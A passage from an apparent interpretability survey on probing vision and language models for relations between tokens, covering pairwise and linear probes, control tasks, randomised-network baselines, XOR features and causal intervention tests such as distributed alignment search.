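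Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The best layer of each model gave these results with the quadratic probe:

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| ViT-L, trained on image labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
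| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

DINOv2 learns to produce consistent features for different views of the same image, while MAE learns to fill in missing patches.

#### Why the linear probe had to lose

The linear probe did much worse than the quadratic one, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form. But a linear probe would do badly on this task whatever the network had computed. Theirs uses the same weights for both patches, so its score has the symmetric additive form f(x) + f(y). Separate weights would have raised the best accuracy it could reach, but the score would still be additive. If a₁ and a₂ are patches of one object and b₁ and b₂ patches of another, the "same" pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) have the same total score as the "different" pairs (a₁, b₂) and (b₁, a₂), so by the four-pair argument the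 probe cannot classify all four correctly. This holds at every layer, however much context the patches' states contain. A network that reads only two tokens can store the answer for that pair in a token's state, but here the same state of a₁ is used in comparisons with every other patch. A linear probe may still beat 72.6% by recognising patches of large objects, such as sky or walls, which have many partners on the same object.

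A pairwise probe is therefore the right choice here, but its 90.2% is not in itself evidence that the network groups patches into objects. Two patches of a red car look alike, and a pairwise probe can compare their appearance even if the network has not grouped them.

The changes across layers and models are better evidence. In DINOv2-Large, the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the same images began to rise in the middle layers and peaked in the later ones, so the network's processing had made the relation easier to read. In MAE, which has a network of similar size, the accuracy of the same kind of probe stayed close to the baseline at every layer. Its best result was below the 77.16% that Li and colleagues report for a rule that applies a single threshold to the distance between patch embeddings.

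The quadratic probe also beat the class-based probe, which suggests that it used more than the class of each patch, such as the fact that both show a car. Its lead over the object-based probe is harder to interpret, because the object-based probe has to sort patches into ten numbered slots whose meaning changes from image to image. Some of its errors may come from the difficulty of training it.

Li and colleagues also tested simpler similarity measures, such as the cosine of the angle between two states, and found that the quadratic probe did better. Their printed formulas for these baselines put a minus sign in front of the similarity, which would make similar patches less likely to count as the same object. If the experiments also used the minus sign, these baselines are too weak to be a useful comparison.

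#### Four red vehicles

One test of what the probe's score measured at each depth used an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches by surface features such as colour. In the middle layers, the scores increasingly distinguished individual vehicles, and in the later layers they began to group all the red cars as one object. A patch's coordinates also became harder to recover with a linear probe at layer 21.

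Li and colleagues prove that, in a transformer layer, identical patches can differ in their hidden states only because of their positions. The middle layers must therefore have used position to separate the two identical cars. This could mean that the network had computed where each car begins and ends, or only that neighbouring patches had similar states.

#### Shuffling the signal

An ablation removes or scrambles part of a network's activations to see what depends on it. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues used the probe's W to pick out the part of each state that carries the same-object signal, and shuffled that part among the patches of an image. They then retrained linear heads to segment the image and scored them by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

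| | No change | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, regions by class | 44.14% | 41.03% | 39.20% |
| mIoU, individual objects | 35.14% | 31.39% | 28.19% |
| DINO training loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 |

In the opposite experiment, they used the true outlines to replace each patch's signal with the average for its object. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.02% but slightly lowered the score for classes, to 43.59%.

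The damage from shuffling shows that this part of the state matters, though shuffling any sizeable part might also do harm. Shuffling a random part of the same size would help separate the two explanations. The gain from the true outlines is more specific evidence, because it appears on tasks that require telling objects apart. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on such tasks. They also found only a modest correlation between the probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights (0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers).

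### How the score depends on distance

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbouring patches. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) tested this by training probes on balanced pairs and measuring how often they recognised that two patches belonged to the same object as the distance between the patches varied.

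On the COCO image collection, with an early layer of DINOv3, the rate fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. An exponential curve fitted the decline well:

P(same | distance δ) = a · e^(−δ/λ) + c

Here λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c was about 0.43. The decline barely depended on object size once distance was fixed. On another dataset, accuracy on same-object pairs dropped from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more, mainly because large objects contain more distant pairs.

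Singal expected the decline because neighbouring patches have similar features. He gives more weight to the floor, but a floor of 0.43 means the probe missed most of the distant pairs. The floor is evidence of a link between distant patches of the same object only if the probe outputs "same" less often for equally distant patches of different objects.

Object class explains part of what remains at long distances. When two patches lay on different objects, the DINOv2 probe correctly separated them 13.5 percentage points less often if the objects shared a class than if they didn't. For cosine similarity with a tuned threshold, the gap was 4.8 points. The probe had therefore picked up more about class than raw similarity provides, which fits with the later layers merging the red cars.

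The decline appeared with three types of probe, and Singal concludes that it comes from the representation, not the decoder. The probe called linear takes the entry-by-entry product of the two states as input, so it is a diagonal pairwise probe. The MLP probe also receives these products. All three probes can compare appearance on their own, so they are less independent of one another than they seem. In DINOv3, the drop ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe.

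Together, the two studies suggest that DINOv2 and similar models make it easier to tell whether nearby patches share an object, and that a pairwise probe can read this. The models don't seem to give every patch a stable label for the object it belongs to.

### Decoding a fact from one state

Studies of stored facts usually read a single state, that of the subject. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, gave the language model GPT-J prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the" and asked whether one linear map could replace the layers between the state of "Miles Davis" and the answer "trumpet". Their map has the form

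o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the subject's state and o is the final state that predicts the answer. They didn't train the map as a probe. W is the derivative of the model's own computation, averaged over eight examples, and β is a constant that corrects for the map's tendency to understate changes.

They tested 47 relations on facts that GPT-J knew. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for most subjects. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The map did poorly when applied to the subject's raw embedding, so the early layers must have made the fact linearly readable.

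Such a lookup doesn't compare two given terms. A linear probe on the concatenated vectors of a country and a city can't check whether the city is the capital, because it adds a score for the country to a score for the city. The scores for Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris therefore have the same sum as those for Japan–Paris and France–Tokyo, so the probe can't rank both correct pairs above both wrong ones.

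A linear map for the fact does tell us which probe could do the check. If t is the output vector of the proposed answer, its score under the map is

t · (βWs + b) = β t^T W s + t · b

This is a pairwise score with an added linear term. A pairwise probe can therefore test a proposed answer when the fact is linearly decodable from the subject, even if the network has never compared the subject with that answer.

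#### Newer work on relational linearity

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the state of a sentence to predict how the model would answer a question about it, such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?" The probe's input did not include the question. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe matched the model's answers about tense and truthfulness with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher (F1 measures classification performance from 0 to 1). The probe could read language and tense in early layers, but it read truthfulness best in the middle layers.

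The probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong. When asked whether sentences were subjective, Llama-3.1 scored 0.63, slightly below the score from always giving the most common answer. The probe still predicted the model's answers with an F1 of 0.88. Although these studies use the term "relations", tense and truthfulness are properties of a single sentence, so success in predicting them does not show whether a probe would work for comparisons between two sentences.

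*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why such maps can work. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store facts by making each subject's embedding a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as birthplace and occupation. A small MLP selects the attribute that matches the relation in the prompt. For a fixed relation, selecting the attribute is a linear operation. The embedding needs only about R log N dimensions for N subjects and R relations.

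In trained toy models, a frozen MLP could produce correct answers about an entirely new set of facts once the subjects were given suitable new embeddings. The MLP had learned to select an attribute, and the embeddings contained the facts.

### Tensor-product probes

A set of linear probes gives a separate direction for each feature, which can hide how the features are related. Zhang and McCoy illustrate this with the sequence 2, 1, 7. Adding up one vector per number would lose the order. Using a separate vector for every combination of number and position would keep the order but treat "1 in second place" and "1 in third place" as unrelated.

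A tensor product representation uses one vector for each content item, called a filler, and one for each place, called a role. It multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of its role and adds up the resulting matrices:

B = f₂ r_first^T + f₁ r_second^T + f₇ r_third^T

To read the second place, we need a vector u whose dot product is 1 with r_second and 0 with the other roles. Then Bu = f₁. This step is linear, so a linear probe can read what is in each place. Checking whether the first and third places hold the same number also requires comparing two fillers that both come from B, for instance by multiplying them, so the score is quadratic in a single hidden state.

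Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe of this form for the Othello network. The 64 squares are the roles, and "mine", "theirs" and "empty" are the fillers. The probe maps the hidden state h linearly to a matrix B(h) and gives square s and filler c the score

r_s^T B(h) f_c

Once trained, r_s and f_c are fixed, so the probe still computes a weighted sum of the entries of h. It can't read anything that ordinary linear probes could not, and both types reached 99% accuracy. But it also describes how the 192 separate directions (64 squares times three fillers) are related.

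It did this with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether this reduction was possible simply because the 192 directions lie in a smaller space. They compressed the linear probes to about the same number of parameters with a standard low-rank approximation, and accuracy fell to 85%.

The learned square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variance in similarity between squares. They explained 24% when the same type of probe was trained on artificial states made by adding a random vector for each square and filler. The layout in the square vectors therefore comes partly from the network's states and partly from the data and the probe's form.

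Using the probe's directions to change a piece in the network's board state also changed its predicted legal moves almost exactly as the rules require, though edits with ordinary linear probes did this too. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that the network itself uses tensor products. A researcher also has to know the roles and fillers in advance, which is easy for a board game and much harder for ordinary text.

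### Simple or complex probes?

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favor simple probes because a linear probe can compute little itself, so if it can read a relation, the network has probably already computed that relation. An MLP probe can compute more, so it may succeed several layers earlier, before the network has compared the tokens.

The argument for more complex probes is that a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the layer lacks the relation. The network may store the relation in another form, as with black and white pieces in Othello, or the task may be impossible for any linear score, as with patches of an image. If a flexible probe with plenty of data also fails, fewer explanations remain. MAE's 76.3% is informative because the probe could compare patches in many ways and still found little usable information.

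Both arguments hold because one family of probes can contain another. A pairwise probe with linear terms can do anything a linear probe can do. So if the smaller family succeeds, the larger one can too, and anything the larger family cannot do, the smaller one cannot do either. With little training data, however, a larger probe may do worse than a smaller one because it overfits. Control tasks and reset networks help measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning.

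Hernandez and colleagues computed their map from the model's own derivatives instead of training a probe, which could have learned the task by itself. Valer and colleagues later found that an adapted version of this method missed linear structure that their trained probe detected, for example for tense. The method also depended strongly on its settings, so its failure to find structure is weak evidence that the structure is absent.

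An attention head computes x^T W_QK y, so a relation that a low-rank pairwise probe can read is in a form that some head in the next layer could use. Restricting the probe to additive scores would exclude this kind of product, which the network computes in every layer. The model's actual heads may not use the relation, however, as the weak correlations with attention in DINOv2 show.

For two given tokens, it is best to run several probes at every layer and compare where each begins to succeed. A pairwise probe on both states may be almost perfect from the embeddings onwards, whether or not the network compares the tokens. If a linear probe on the second token's state stays near chance until layer 8 and then rises to 98%, the network probably compared them at about that layer.

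## Judging a probe that succeeds

A linear probe whose accuracy jumps to 98% at layer 8 suggests that the network compared the two tokens there, but a high score can have other causes. The probe may have made the comparison itself, as a pairwise probe or an MLP can. The labels may be correlated with particular tokens, so that the probe can score well by recognising a common word. Or the probe may have memorised which pairs carried which label. Researchers have several controls for these causes, but none rules out all of them. Even if the network did compare the tokens, its output may not depend on the result.

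### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task keeps the probe's inputs and its possible answers but makes the labels arbitrary. For part-of-speech tagging, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

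Hewitt and Liang built a second control, this one for a relation between words. The real task, dependency-edge prediction, is to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: pick itself, pick the first word of the sentence, or pick the last. The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention.

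| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges, pairwise | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are equally accurate, but the MLP can also memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. On dependency edges, the MLP learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar. Cutting the part-of-speech MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the arbitrary tags to 80.6% but barely changed its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, did little to improve the MLPs' selectivity.

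Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible model for a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. They also point out that a control task removes the ambiguity of real language, because it gives a word like "love" the same label every time, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

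Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a model with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's results, however, a linear probe's control accuracy was higher on an untrained recurrent network (about 76%) than on ELMo's second layer (65%), where word identity is harder to read.

Relations pose a bigger problem, because a probe can compare two tokens without memorising anything. Suppose the hidden states hold only one-hot token identities and the task is balanced same-different. As a control, we give every ordered pair of tokens a fixed random label and test the probe on further occurrences of the same pairs.

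The diagonal pairwise probe, with score Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b, gets 100% on the real task. On the control, it can fit the label of each "same" pair through that token's own weight, but it gives every "different" pair the score b, so it gets only about half of those right. Its control accuracy is therefore about 75% and its selectivity about 25 points, nearly as high as that of the linear part-of-speech probe, even though the layer has not compared the tokens. A probe with a full W can give every pair its own score, so it reaches 100% on both tasks and has zero selectivity on the same hidden states.

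High selectivity makes memorising a less likely explanation for a probe's success, but a probe for a relation may still have computed the relation itself rather than read it from the representation. High selectivity therefore doesn't establish that the representation encodes the relation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

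### Token identities as a baseline

A more direct check is to train a probe on the token identities alone. There are two useful versions of this baseline.

An additive probe on the token identities measures how well individual tokens predict the label. Suppose half the pairs are "same", 70% of those are "the the", and 10% of the "different" pairs start with "the". Using only the first token, a probe that predicts "same" when that token is "the" and "different" otherwise gets (70% + 90%)/2 = 80% of pairs right, which is above the 75% ceiling for balanced data.

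The other version, like the Othello check described earlier, gives the identities to the same type of probe the researcher used on the hidden states. If a pairwise probe gets 97% on the token embeddings and 98% at layer 8, the layer 8 score is not evidence that the network compared the tokens.

It is harder to decide which identities the baseline should include. Researchers who probe a single hidden state have often assumed that the probe can't combine information from several words, because it receives only one word's state. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much such a state reveals about the neighbouring words. ("Linear context" here means the surrounding words in order, not information that a linear probe can read.)

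Each probe had 64 hidden units and was trained to predict, from a single BERT hidden state, the word at a fixed distance from that state's position, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the embedding layer, accuracy for neighbouring words was between 6% and 12%, which a probe can achieve because some words tend to occur together. Accuracy peaked at 62.3% for the next word, in layer 3, and at 51.2% for the previous word, in layer 2. The best accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away.

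Exact matches understate what a probe could use, because a different form of the right word would often work just as well. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a context-only hypothesis, that a successful probe may be using only the identities of neighbouring words. In their view, anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and none of the usual baselines can do so. Control tasks with random labels test only memorising, and a comparison with the embedding layer doesn't help because that layer contains no information about the neighbouring words.

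They also note that nobody seems to have proved that a particular probe cannot learn a particular task from a particular set of embeddings. The four-pair argument proves this for sameness when the probe is linear and the identities are stored additively. The context-only hypothesis is therefore a serious objection to an MLP probe that detects sameness in BERT, but a much weaker one to a linear probe. It would still apply to a linear probe if the network's normalisation had made the stored identities interact.

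### New pairs and new tokens

When researchers split labelled examples at random, the same pair of tokens often ends up in both the training and the test set. A probe that has memorised the pair then gets the test example right. Keeping all examples of a pair in the same set prevents this, but the probe may still depend on what it learned about each token separately.

The stricter test holds out tokens. With 100 tokens, we might train on pairs from 80 of them and test on pairs from the other 20, leaving out pairs that mix the two groups. Training never sets the weights for the 20 new tokens in the diagonal probe on one-hot identities, so the probe gives every new pair the same score, b, and does no better than chance on balanced data.

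On dense embeddings, where many tokens share each entry, the same probe might succeed on new tokens by learning weights close to W = I. That success therefore doesn't show whether the network or the probe made the comparison, so the embedding baseline is still necessary.

### Reset networks

Another control keeps the probe and the data but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. If the probe scores just as well, the trained weights can't explain the score. Hewitt and Liang used a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, so words could influence one another, but not in any learned way.

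| Hidden states | Part of speech, linear | Dependency edges, pairwise | Dependency edges, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 84.5% | 89.5% |

Part of speech mostly depends on the word itself, and the trained network's best layer adds less than one point. For the relation between words, that layer adds almost ten points with a pairwise probe but only six with an MLP, which can compute more itself and so relies less on the network.

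Kunz and Kuhlmann warn against reading too much into a probe's higher accuracy on a trained network than on an untrained one. The trained network may only encode neighbouring words better, leaving the probe to compute the relation between them. Kunz and Kuhlmann mention an earlier finding that one attention head in BERT's third layer attends to the next word. A random head is unlikely to do this reliably, so an MLP probe that tests whether adjacent words are the same could do better on trained BERT than on BERT with its weights reset, even if BERT never compared the words.

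#### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds a broader criticism around reset networks. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions shown.

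The paper reproduces this mistake by running 300 film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant without a correction for the number of tests. A simple probe on the same states also scored above chance.

A correction removes the false correlations, but it doesn't help with a probe whose score is well above guessing and no better than what a random network gives. The paper therefore proposes a different comparison. Researchers should run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

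p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 20, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With B = 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three linear probes, with 100 randomised networks each:

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
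| Part of speech, BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Much better, even at the embeddings | Clearly better by the final layers |

For the place names, the randomised networks kept their trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings.

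The paper also recommends stating how uncertain a result is and exactly what it is evidence for. One error it lists is citing a probe's success at reading a concept as evidence that the network computes that concept.

It suggests several alternatives to a fully random network that take less computation, such as shuffling the labels, randomising one block of layers, or rotating the hidden states at random. The rotation is useless for judging a linear probe's accuracy because the rotated states support exactly the same accuracy as the originals. A probe with weights w scores a state h by w · h, and after any rotation R, the weights Rw give the rotated state Rh the same score, since Rw · Rh = w · h.

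All three labels in these experiments are partly readable from individual words, which is why the randomised networks did so well. The paper notes that a label no linear probe can read from the tokens would be a useful contrast, and XOR is such a label.

### The XOR of two unrelated features

*Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Marks's (2024) finding that a linear probe could often read the XOR of two features from a language model's hidden states, even when the model had no apparent use for it. Marks had expected the opposite.

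He used statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each in an affirmative and a negated version. He put "Alice:" before both versions for half the cities and "Bob:" for the other half. He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop after layer 14, a vector of 5,120 numbers. He trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

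The probes could read whether the speaker was Alice and whether the statement contained "not". They could also read the XOR of the two almost perfectly. The XOR is true for Alice's affirmative statements and Bob's negated ones, a grouping with no obvious meaning.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | true | false |
| **Bob** | false | true |

If the full stop's state had only a speaker part and a negation part, added together, the probe could have reached at most 75%, for example with the rule "the speaker is Alice or the sentence is negated". The state must therefore have contained a term that depended on both features together. Since a linear probe can't produce such a term, the network must have computed it.

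Marks also subtracted the average state of the negated statements from the state of each negated statement, and did the same for the affirmative ones. After this, a linear probe could no longer detect whether a statement was negated, but it could still read the XOR. He got similar results when he moved the name to the end of the statement, and when he replaced the statements with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

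#### The reset version of LLaMA

One possible explanation is that any deep stack of nonlinear layers produces XORs by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers in each of LLaMA's weight matrices along one dimension, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of its weights.

Probes on the reset network could still read the speaker and the negation, because the word "Alice" has the same embedding wherever it occurs. But the XOR probe did not beat the 75% accuracy of the "Alice or not" rule, so the trained weights must have contributed something that the shuffled weights did not.

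With only one reset network, the p-value from the salmon paper's formula can't be lower than 1/2. The result is still convincing because the 75% limit is proven for additive states, and the trained model far exceeded it.

But random layers can produce XORs under some conditions. In a quick simulation, another researcher passed artificial inputs through ten random MLPs. A linear probe could not read the XOR of two input features when each appeared once, but it could when the input contained many copies of each. Features in language models are often redundant, though perhaps not to this degree.

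#### Scores below 50%

Some of the probes on the reset network scored well below 50%, although a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. The cause was the way the data were split. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set gets all five true statements and three of the false ones. The probe learns to associate "India" with "true", so it tends to mislabel the two statements left for testing, which are both false.

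In a small balanced dataset, any accidental pattern in the training part is reversed in the test part. Marks had 1,500 statements of each kind and more than 5,000 numbers per state, so the probes could easily pick up such patterns. He later repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check for this problem.

The flaw is unlikely to have inflated the XOR result. The two versions of a statement have the same speaker but differ in negation, so they have opposite XOR labels. A probe that memorised a city's label from one version would get the other version wrong. For the same reason, though, the split may have lowered the reset network's score and made the contrast between the two networks look somewhat larger than it is.

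#### Why would a model contain these XORs?

Marks favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features which happen to correlate with combinations of the two features. For example, it is useful for a model to represent "Michael Jordan", the AND of a first name and a last name. Once an AND is available, a linear probe can read the XOR, as in the two-bit example. Speaker and negation have no such natural combination, but many weakly related features might together provide the same signal. The reset network can't test this explanation because it computes no useful features.

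Another proposal is that features interfere with one another. Suppose that one attention head helps to bring both the speaker and the negation to the full stop. Its attention weights must sum to one, so if it attends to "not" it attends less to "Alice", and the trace of "Alice" in the state becomes slightly weaker. Let h(s, n) be the average state for speaker s and negation n. The interference then makes the difference

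Δ = h(Alice, not) + h(Bob, no not) − h(Alice, no not) − h(Bob, not)

nonzero. For an additive state, Δ is exactly zero. If Δ has any part outside the plane spanned by the two features, a linear probe can use that part to separate the four averages in any way, provided that other variation doesn't hide it. The model would then contain the XOR without having a component that computes it for a purpose.

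A third suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations because it isn't yet determined which ones later layers will use. If so, training a model to be sparse should remove the useless XORs.

Interference and accidental correlation both predict a faint XOR, and Marks's data provide some evidence for this. Negation and speaker lay along the first and third largest directions of variation, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

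The effect may also not be general. In a preliminary result, another researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon product reviews and trained probes on a different model, using a random sample of 100,000 reviews. The probes reached over 90% accuracy on the speaker and on the review's sentiment. On the XOR of the two, they reached at most 75%, depending on the layer, which is no better than an OR rule would do.

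#### What XORs mean for a probe's generalisation

If models represent XORs as strongly as ordinary features, probes should fail whenever the data change. Suppose we train a probe for feature a on data where feature b is always false. On these data, a and a XOR b have the same value, so the probe uses both. When b is true, they have opposite values, so the probe should fail.

For example, suppose a is +1 or −1, and the hidden state contains a with strength p and the XOR with strength q. A probe that weights each direction in proportion to its strength has the score (p² + q²)a on the training data and (p² − q²)a when b is true. If p = q, the second score is zero, so what the probe learned does not transfer. If p is twice q, the score falls from 5q²a to 3q²a but still has the right sign.

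In Marks's data, a probe trained to detect whether Alice's statements were true also worked on Bob's, but a probe trained on affirmative statements worked much less well on negated ones. *Compressed Computation* offers a reason why probes can generalise even though XORs are readable. In its small trained network, both a feature and an XOR could be read linearly, but the XOR needed larger weights (a weight vector about 2.4 times as long, going by the reported coefficients). Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the plain feature. This explanation comes from a toy model, and the paper does not replicate Marks's result in a language model.

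A linear probe can correctly detect a comparison that the model does not use. If a probe scores well on balanced data, scores poorly on the reset network and succeeds on new tokens, that is strong evidence that the trained layers produced the relation, but it does not show that later layers depend on it.

### Changing the relation and watching the output

To test whether a network uses a relation, researchers change the relation encoded in the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Lepori and colleagues did this with the vision transformers described in the first section, whose task was to classify whether two pairs of objects had the same relation.

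This task suits the purpose because the relation within each pair is only an intermediate step, and the answer depends on whether the two relations match. If both pairs are "same", changing one of them to "different" should change the answer from "same" to "different". If the other pair is already "different", the same change should turn the answer from "different" to "same". A direction that only pushed the model towards one answer would not produce both effects.

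The design had these steps:

1. They trained CLIP's vision transformer on 6,400 images until it answered at least 97% of new ones correctly.
2. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden states of a pair of objects. The probe's weights gave one direction for "same" and one for "different".
3. They added the "different" direction to the states of a "same" pair, without rescaling it, and let the rest of the network run.
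4. As a control, they added the direction that already matched the pair, for example "same" to a "same" pair.

The opposite direction reliably changed the model's answer at layer 5, while the control had little effect at any layer, so adding a large vector alone does not explain the change. The experiment that shuffled the same-object signal in DINOv2 had no comparable control.

The probe scored just as well in deeper layers, but the intervention mostly failed there, so the probe alone would not have shown that layers 5 and 10 differed. The intervention probably failed because the model had already used the relation, and what remained in the objects' states was a leftover. Consistent with this, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to background patches after layer 6, where later processing may have taken place.

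#### Changing the objects themselves

Lepori and colleagues also looked for the parts of each state that stored an object's colour and shape. They replaced one object's colour with that of an object from another image and checked whether the model now treated the pair as matching. The replacement worked in the early layers, but no better than chance from layer 5 onwards.

Together, the two interventions are the best available evidence of when a network compares two objects. Up to about layer 4, the network's answer depends on the stored colours and shapes. At layer 5, changing them no longer has the intended effect, but changing "same" to "different" does.

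They then tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes the model had never seen, the equivalent of holding out tokens. To turn a "different" pair into a "same" pair, they replaced both objects' colours with the same new vector. The comparison mostly worked when the new vector was the sum of two familiar ones, and somewhat when it was a blend of two. It had limited success when the vector's entries were sampled from the observed range, and failed when the vector was random. The comparison depended on the inputs resembling familiar ones, though the model had not memorised particular objects.

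### When the causal test does the computing

The colour and shape experiments used distributed alignment search. This method starts with a hypothesis about the steps a network takes, such as "compare the first pair, compare the second pair, then compare the results". It then searches for a part of the hidden state that behaves like one of the intermediate values.

To test a candidate part of the network's state, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies that part from the second run into the first. The hypothesis predicts how the output should change. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

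An alignment map first transforms the hidden state so that the intermediate value occupies a fixed set of coordinates. After the swap, the map's inverse turns the result back into a hidden state. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations and similar linear operations, but the definition does not require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test can always succeed. For any network and any hypothesised algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect match. The proof assumes that:

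- there are countably many possible inputs
- every hidden state determines the input
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's steps in order

These conditions are mild. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second for the last-token states of GPT-type models. It lets a flexible map compute the intermediate value from the input, just as an MLP probe can compute a relation from two token identities. The third means that, after the swap, the map can always write back some state that gives the required answer.

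#### Results on random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps in practice. In one task, the network receives two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. This has the same structure as the task with two pairs of objects. On a small MLP with random weights, their most flexible map reached more than 80% interchange accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

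On the trained version of this network, linear maps worked well in the first two layers and much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps had near-maximum accuracy in every layer. The linear results alone would normally suggest that the comparisons become harder to manipulate in later layers, so a conclusion about where the network makes a comparison can depend on the choice of map.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people and then mention one again, as in "Kristi gave it to". The model must supply the other name. The hypothesised intermediate value is whether the repeated name matches the first or the second name, which is a relation between tokens.

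| Model | Solves the task? | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M parameters, random weights | No | Perfect alignment |
| 31M and 70M parameters, fully trained | No | High, but below the random versions |
| 160M and 410M parameters, random weights | No | Perfect alignment |
| 160M and 410M parameters, fully trained | Yes | Perfect or nearly perfect alignment |

The test therefore gave a positive result for the relation even in networks that had learned nothing. In the 410M model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps.

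Even flexible maps failed on the hypothesis that the small MLP copies the first input vector and uses it later, with every type of map staying around 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their map, since further experiments indicated that the hidden states contained the vector's identity.

#### Which causal tests remain informative

Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect alignment on the 410M model only once it was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. A linear causal test can therefore still distinguish a trained network from a random one, but it assumes that the network stores the relation linearly. If that assumption is false, the test may miss a relation that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow, and compare this to the unresolved argument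 over simple and complex probes.

The controls for probes also apply to causal tests. Running the same search on a network whose weights have been reset shows how much interchange accuracy the map can achieve without anything the network learned in training. Earlier studies that did this with more restricted methods sometimes found accuracy above chance, so using a linear map does not guarantee that the accuracy comes from what the network learned.

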